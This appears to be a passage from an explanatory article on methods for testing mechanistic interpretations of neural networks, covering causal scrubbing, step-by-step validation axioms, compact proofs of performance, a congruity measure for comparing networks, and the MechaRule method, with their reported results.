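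Exceptions remain a serious problem, because a rule with thousands of them may be impossible to state usefully. The other two difficulties are about finding an interpretation more than testing it. Researchers can explore one network freely, write down what they find, and then test it on networks they haven't examined.

### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published *Causal Scrubbing*, an early attempt to test interpretations systematically. The experimenter draws one diagram of the network's calculations and another of the proposed procedure, then matches their parts. If the proposal is right, replacing many of the activations should not affect the network's behaviour. The experimenter replaces all of these at once and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

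Suppose an observer thinks that part A of a network checks whether the first of three numbers is greater than 3, that part B does the same for the second number, that part D records whether either check succeeded, and that part C is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), the experimenter can replace A's activation with its value on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. C's activation can come from any input. Interchange interventions usually test whether a swap produces a predicted change, while causal scrubbing tests whether the behaviour stays the same under changes that shouldn't matter if the interpretation is right.

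Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. The main hypothesis concerned three attention heads, which are separate units of the attention mechanism. Two of them were supposed to check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has as many opening as closing brackets. The third was supposed to check that no bracket closes before it opens, which rules out "())(". When the researchers added a claim about how the first two heads get their information, 88% of the performance survived. When they instead added a claim about the third head, 84% survived, and with both claims, 72%. These drops showed more clearly that the interpretation was incomplete as it became more precise.

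They also studied how a small language model continues repeated patterns, for example by predicting "B" after "A" because "A B" occurred earlier in the text. The usual explanation preserved only 35% of the performance. After they allowed the model to compare three consecutive words instead of one, and made several other changes, this rose to 86%. But they revised the hypothesis while watching the score, so the 86% measures how well the final version fits. They would need to test it on fresh text to measure how well it predicts.

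Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. It can also give a good score to an incomplete hypothesis. For example, a model may contain parts that restrain a rough heuristic, and these parts worsen its performance on inputs where the heuristic works. Leaving them out of the hypothesis then improves the score, which can hide other omissions.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers, later wrote that the main contribution had been negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research within months. He thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of anything but a toy model, and he suspected that others avoided the method partly because it made their explanations look bad. But another commenter reported that the existing interpretation for modular addition held up quite well.

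### Checking every step

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) require an interpretation to match the network's internal states as well as its answers. They treat the interpretation as a program whose steps correspond to successive parts of the network. The observer must supply translations from activations into the program's symbols and back.

Four axioms then specify what to compare. Two require the program's internal states to match the network's after each step, both when the program runs from the input and when each step starts from the network's actual state. The other two require the network to give the same answer when the program replaces its early parts or any single part. Testing single steps is not enough because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong for 5% of inputs, and no two steps are wrong for the same input, the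 whole program is wrong for half of the inputs.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a transformer that solves a logic problem called 2-SAT. The input is a formula such as "(x0 or x1) and (x1 or not x2)", and the network has to determine whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes the formula true. Setting x0 to true and both x1 and x2 to false satisfies this one. Their formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the network was right 99.76% of the time.

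They concluded that the first half of the network sorts the symbols into clauses and the second half checks the possible ways to assign true or false to the variables. Five variables allow 32 assignments, and 34 hidden units respond to different sets of them. If any of these units is strongly active, the network answers that the formula can be true.

The researchers compared two readings of the 34 units. In the simple reading, a unit is active if any choice from a certain set makes the formula true. The other reading uses decision trees, which can also express that some choices make a unit less active. The table gives the upper limits of the 95% confidence intervals for these units' error rates.

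| Test | Simple reading | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Program's state compared with the network's | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Network's answer after the program replaces these parts | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The simple reading is slightly better when judged only by the answers, but it gets the internal state wrong for nearly a third of the formulas. A test that looks only at the output would have picked the less accurate description of what the units do. Even the decision trees get the internal state wrong for nearly a fifth of the formulas. The axioms provide an error rate but don't set an acceptable limit, so the observer still has to decide whether this is good enough.

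The results also depend on details that are easy to choose after the test. The program matched the clauses from the first half of the network perfectly on the test set if "x0 or x1" and "x1 or x0" counted as the same clause. If their order mattered, the error was about 85%. Ignoring order was reasonable because the later parts of the network largely ignore it too. When writing the program's symbols back into the network, the researchers set each active unit to 2, although they counted any activation above 0.5 as active. Without this boost, the replacement changed 13.5% of the answers under the simple reading and 24.9% under the decision trees.

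Modular addition is a more extreme case. Palumbo and colleagues tested the interpretation by Nanda and colleagues and found no mismatches when they counted two internal states as equal if both had the same effect on the rest of the computation. When they instead rounded the values in the second step to one decimal place, the error was 100%. Anyone stating an interpretation before the test therefore has to specify when two states count as equal.

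### Proofs as a measure of understanding

Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it performs well without trying every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this idea to measure the quality of interpretations in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They count an interpretation as good if it leads to a short proof that guarantees an accuracy close to the network's actual accuracy.

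In one study, 151 small transformers learned to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, they were right on 99.92% of the 16,777,216 possible inputs. The researchers examined one network and found that it attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. They then confirmed this on all 151. On average, a number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it.

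| Strategy | Calculations in the proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers, and assume the worst order | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers alike | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

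The unexplained dimensions are the values an observer would still have to measure even if the interpretation were right. The second strategy works because of how this design combines its calculations. A list of four different numbers has simpler counterparts of the same length, which have the same largest and last numbers but use at most three of the four. If the network is right about all of these, it is also right about the original list. Checking only the simpler lists cuts the work by a factor of about four million and loses less than five percentage points.

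The proof uses the actual weights and assumes the worst about whatever the interpretation leaves out, so a wrong interpretation weakens the guarantee but can't make it false. The guarantee covers every input in the range, unlike a score on a sample of swaps, though it doesn't extend to lists of five numbers.

A weak guarantee is harder to interpret. Attention in these networks depends on a product of four matrices, and replacing each matrix with a simpler one introduces a small error. These errors mostly don't reinforce one another, but without a reason why, the proof has to assume that they do. This worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, a proof may fail because it assumes the worst case, even though the interpretation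 is largely correct.

According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), proofs of this kind can assess the accuracy and simplicity of any causal explanation, whatever method produced it. In one case, they helped to choose between rival explanations of networks trained to find the single rearrangement of five objects that has the same effect as one rearrangement followed by another. There are 120 rearrangements and so 14,400 pairs. A 2023 study and its successor reached different conclusions about the networks' algorithm. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both had overlooked and used it to combine the two accounts.

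Their explanation guaranteed accuracy of at least 95%, but only for 45% of the networks, with a proof that ran three times faster than trying every pair. They could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone. This is good evidence that the new explanation is more complete, though someone else might have found a better way to turn the old ones into proofs.

Full proofs for language models are not yet possible, but Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved a more limited result about readable stand-ins like the one Lindsey and colleagues used to study Claude. They calculated how far such a stand-in can depart from one layer of the model when words in a sentence change to synonyms. Training the stand-in to limit this departure reduced the possible departure by about 90% for a layer of GPT-2, but they could still guarantee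 the survival of only two or three of its 20 strongest features. They attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the smallest paraphrases.

### Comparing networks without naming the procedure

All these tests begin with a written interpretation. Sun and Toneva instead ask whether two networks share an interpretation, even if nobody knows what it is. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

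Their test starts by altering parts of each network that don't matter for the task, which produces a variant with the same procedure. It then checks whether the variant's internal states are more similar to those of the original than the other network's states are. Similarity here means how well a linear map can turn one set of states into the other. Each round makes this comparison once for each network and scores 1 every time the original is at least as close to its own variant. If s is the total after n rounds, the result is

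congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two networks use the same procedure, the variant should be closer about half the time. The two comparisons then add up to about 1 per round, and congruity is close to 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, the total is 2 per round and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first used a task for which they knew the answer. The networks had to judge whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and built 100 networks for each. Networks with the same procedure had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures, so the measure also reflected how similar the procedures were.

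They then compared language models on completing sentences with the right name. Earlier studies had found different circuits for this task in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. These results agree with the earlier studies, but models in one family also share a design and training data, which could make their internal states similar even if their procedures differed. Two of the Pythia models were also unexpectedly close to GPT-2 models, which Sun and Toneva could not fully explain.

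The test depends on knowing which parts of a network don't matter, and researchers can disagree about that, as the many rival circuits for XOR show. The test is useful mainly because it lets researchers make a prediction about a large model before anyone has interpreted that model. If Pythia-160M and the much larger Pythia-2.8B share a procedure, an interpretation of the small model should pass the same tests on the large one. If it fails them, either the interpretation or the claim of equivalence is wrong.

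### Rules for when a unit matters

Sovrano and colleagues work in the opposite direction. Their method, MechaRule, produces many small statements that experimenters can test separately. A language model examines correct and incorrect answers and proposes conditions that might distinguish them, such as "the first number is divisible by 3" or "the result lies between 175 and 200". Another program combines these conditions into if-then rules for when the answer is correct.

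The next step is to find the units involved. Disabling every unit separately would take too long, so the method disables whole groups and searches further only within groups that could contain an important unit. This works if a strong unit still has a noticeable effect when disabled along with weaker ones. In comparisons with an exhaustive search, the method found 97% of the most influential units with about 2% of the computation. Disabling the units it found also corrected up to 72.8% of the models' arithmetic errors, so some of the units that support right answers on certain sums promote wrong answers on others.

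For each unit, MechaRule then looks for a rule that predicts which answers will change when an experimenter disables that unit. The researchers tested these rules on new cases and counted a rule as good if its predictions correlated with the results at 0.70 or higher. This comes close to stating a small interpretation in advance, with a specified location, intervention, set of new inputs and pass mark. Fewer than a quarter of the units had a good rule, which fits the worry that short rules can't cover all the exceptions. But the rules could use only conditions that the language model had proposed or the researchers had supplied, so some of the remaining units may follow a pattern that neither had described.

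Such a rule also describes when a unit matters, not what it does. Suppose disabling a unit makes the answer wrong whenever the result lies between 175 and 200. The unit might detect results in that range, or it might contribute to every sum but be needed only in that range, where the other units give the right answer too little support. To tell which, an experimenter would have to write down the answer each explanation predicts, then swap the unit's activation between sums.
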